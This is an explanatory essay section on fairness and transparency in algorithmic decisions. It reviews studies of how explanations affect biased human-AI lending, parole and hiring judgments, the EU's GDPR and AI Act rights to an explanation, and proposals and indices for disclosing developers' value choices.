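*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) measured what people did as well as what they thought. The researchers asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model deliberately biased against women. Of each ten applicants, the model approved three of the five men and two of the five women. The model used gender directly for some participants, while for others it used the applicant's university and treated graduates of women's colleges worse.

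Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers disclosed that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that American guidance treats as a warning sign. Where the model used university as a feature, some participants also learned which colleges have mostly female students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

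| Model's bias | What people received | Did more of them see the model as unfair? | Effect on their own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through gender | Explanations | Yes | Less equal |
| Through university | Explanations | No | Less equal |
| Through university | Both disclosures, no explanations | Yes | No significant change |
| Through university | Disclosures with explanations | Yes | More equal |

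Explanations alone led people to approve fewer women, even when the chart had made them aware of the gender bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's advice instead of challenging it. People's accuracy, the usual measure of improvement, rose, but the researchers had also built the bias into the loan outcomes, so anyone who followed the biased model more closely would score better.

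Decisions became more equal when people had the group figure and could also see how it related to the applicant they were assessing. This is good evidence that individual and group information work best together. It is weaker evidence about rejected applicants, because the participants played the lender, and an applicant who recognises the bias has no decision of her own to correct.

The more recent *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) seems to show a larger benefit. The researchers asked 48 people to grant or deny parole in three conditions: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. They generated the charts at random and made the advice wrong half the time. They measured how much each person's accuracy differed between black and white candidates, and the gap was smallest with the charts.

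The number of decisions also differed between conditions, which could explain the result. In a short test, someone who is right 60% of the time regardless of a candidate's race will do better with one group than the other by luck. The last column gives the average gap that luck alone would produce for such a person.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured gap | Gap expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
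| Alone | 8 | 27 points | About 27 points |
| With AI advice | 16 | 17 points | About 19 points |
| With advice and bias charts | 32 | 11 points | About 14 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the experiment and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter. But the measured gaps follow the luck column so closely that the experiment provides little evidence for or against the charts.

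In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further towards giving affected people the group figures. They built a dashboard for a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers, and tested it with 35 human resources workers and 35 job seekers. The dashboard showed four measures of fairness for groups such as women aged 18 to 33. The program's candidates were invented, so the researchers knew which biases the program contained.

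Each participant chose a characteristic and named the group within it that the program treated worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 were correct, 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. Job seekers did about as well as the professionals. The median score on a test of understanding the measures was only 43%, and people with high scores were no more likely to name the right group. Only time spent on the task significantly predicted a correct answer. People's confidence in their understanding mostly reflected how familiar they already were with such measures.

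People without technical training can find a disparity when someone shows them results by group, but deciding what to do about it is harder. Someone who can point to the lowest score but doesn't know what it measures is poorly equipped to choose between equal acceptance rates and equal error rates, and could be persuaded to drop a valid complaint.

### The right to an explanation in European law

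Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

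Lawyers argued for years about whether those words give people a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that they do. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When CK asked why, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that implied very good credit.

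The Court held that the agency must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, however complex the system is. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that an Austrian judge might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so it would have the technical limits of counterfactuals and would give no information about groups.

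Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that such a general exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.

This arrangement could matter for groups as well as individuals. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed giving CK a list of scores the agency produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's explanation. Under the ruling, a judge might examine such a list even if CK could not. But the judge would be deciding what CK may know about her own result, and nobody would have to compare the scores of men and women.

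Enforcement can also be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency owed CK more information, and she was still trying to get it when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap, since an employer can say that a recruiter made the final decision. The Court narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. A star rating that recruiters glance at before reading a CV may or may not meet that test.

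### Article 86 and the postponement of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses credit. If a decision significantly affects someone and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand an explanation from the organisation that used the system. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An employer may struggle to give this explanation if only the vendor knows how the software works.

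The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) stressed that the original date still applied to other duties.

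Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the postponement does not apply to it and the right to an explanation has existed since August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which is postponed. A company could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use Article 86 before then. Both readings are reasonable. Until that date, an applicant who wants an explanation has a stronger legal basis in the GDPR.

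### Whether the law requires companies to disclose value choices

In a full answer under the GDPR, the agency might tell CK that her age and address lowered her score, and that she would have passed with a different address. It would not have to say why it thought using addresses was acceptable, or how many reliable customers it was willing to turn away to avoid one who would not pay.

CK's lawyers could argue that the "principles" behind a score include what it is meant to predict. They would have a good case, because the Court said that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision, and it is hard to contest a score without knowing what it measures. But even under this reading, the company would have to disclose only the target. The judgment does not require it to describe the alternatives it rejected or explain why it chose that target. Article 86 does not either,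 since "the main elements of the decision" most naturally means the factors in one person's case.

The AI Act's rules on technical documentation come much closer, because they require developers of high-risk systems to record their key design choices, the reasons for them, and what they designed the system to optimise for. But developers must show these records to the authorities, not to applicants or patients. The duty is in Chapter III, so for most systems it does not begin until December 2027.

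### Documentation, monitoring and participation

Legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed several ways to give people what an individual explanation leaves out. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that people may understand a model's rule perfectly and still be unable to judge whether it is justified. They recommended that developers document the choices behind the rule and their reasons. Nora could then read why the designers had counted length of employment. Like any design record, though, this documentation could include only what the developers were aware of.

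Joshua Kroll's *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) rejects the idea that some systems are beyond understanding. Whoever builds or operates a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and others can check that decision against the system's inputs, outputs and outcomes. Such checks can find unintended harms, and they produce the group figures that an individual explanation lacks. New York City already requires something similar for some hiring software. Employers must publish the results of a yearly audit that compares selection or scoring rates by sex and race, but not for parents returning to work.

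Value-based transparency combines the two approaches. An organisation states which values it considered in the design, then reports how far the finished system realises them. Amsterdam's public register of algorithms shows why the results are needed. In April 2024, in the performance section of its entry for a program to detect illegal holiday rentals, the city discussed how to stop that type of model from fitting its data too closely, but did not report how often the program was right. A hospital using value-based transparency might state that it wants to treat patients according to need, then publish how ill black patients are compared with white patients who have the same score. Readers could then tell whether they objected to the aim or to the result.

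Developers already have standard forms for some of this information. A model card describes a model's intended uses and how well it performs, often for separate groups, and a datasheet describes how a dataset was collected and labelled. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) points out that model cards and datasheets have a section for ethical considerations but give no guidance on identifying them. Technical staff often struggle to recognise ethical issues, so a developer can fill in the form honestly and still leave out what matters most to the people affected.

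Yurrita and colleagues therefore want those people to take part in assessing a system. They arrange values in a circle, with related values such as privacy and security next to each other and conflicting values such as privacy and explainability on opposite sides. The circle is meant to help people with different interests see which conflicts they have to negotiate, but it doesn't include a method for settling them.

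The timing of participation matters a great deal. Users of Verheyden and colleagues' dashboard could change how much each fairness measure counted towards a group's overall score, but this didn't change which vacancies the program suggested. At CarCorp, people with poor credit could have contributed much more before the team gave up its plan to match them with dealers, because that decision would have been made by the time there was a model to explain.

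Participation can also make people feel better about a system without changing it. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2019 with an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer, but letting members discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups left it unchanged. Perhaps they concluded that no better division existed, or perhaps they just liked being consulted. A company could exploit the second effect by inviting comments it doesn't intend to use.

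Participants may also misunderstand what they are voting on. Verheyden and colleagues suggest testing people's understanding and giving more weight to those who do well. This would reduce the influence of confident mistakes, but it could also discount the views of people with the most relevant experience. A woman who has been out of work for six years may fail a quiz on impact ratios and still know better than the other participants how a rule about recent employment affects people like her. Teaching participants before they decide would avoid this problem, though it would take more time than most companies allow.

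### How much developers disclose

The best regular measurements cover the makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute and how people use their models after release.

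Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, explains that the researchers added indicators and made several existing ones stricter. They also scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which brought the total to 13. The fall in the average score therefore does not mean that the same companies withdrew almost a third of what they used to publish, and the low average is more informative than the fall.

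Secrecy about training data makes it much harder to work out a model's values, even when the company has published a specification of the values it intends the model to have. It is also hard to find out whom a model affects when its uses are kept secret.

Companies that let anyone download their models may still disclose little about how they made them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. An investigator can study the activations of such a model or train it further, as in many of the experiments on language models, but cannot trace a preference back to the text it came from. Mozilla also describes a fuller release, in which a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of a national model it had trained.

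A job applicant would gain little directly from any of this. The index covers the makers of general-purpose models, but a company that builds a hiring product on one of these models adds its own data, target and cut-off. Those choices determine who gets an interview, and the company could publish nothing about them even if the model's makers had published everything about the model.
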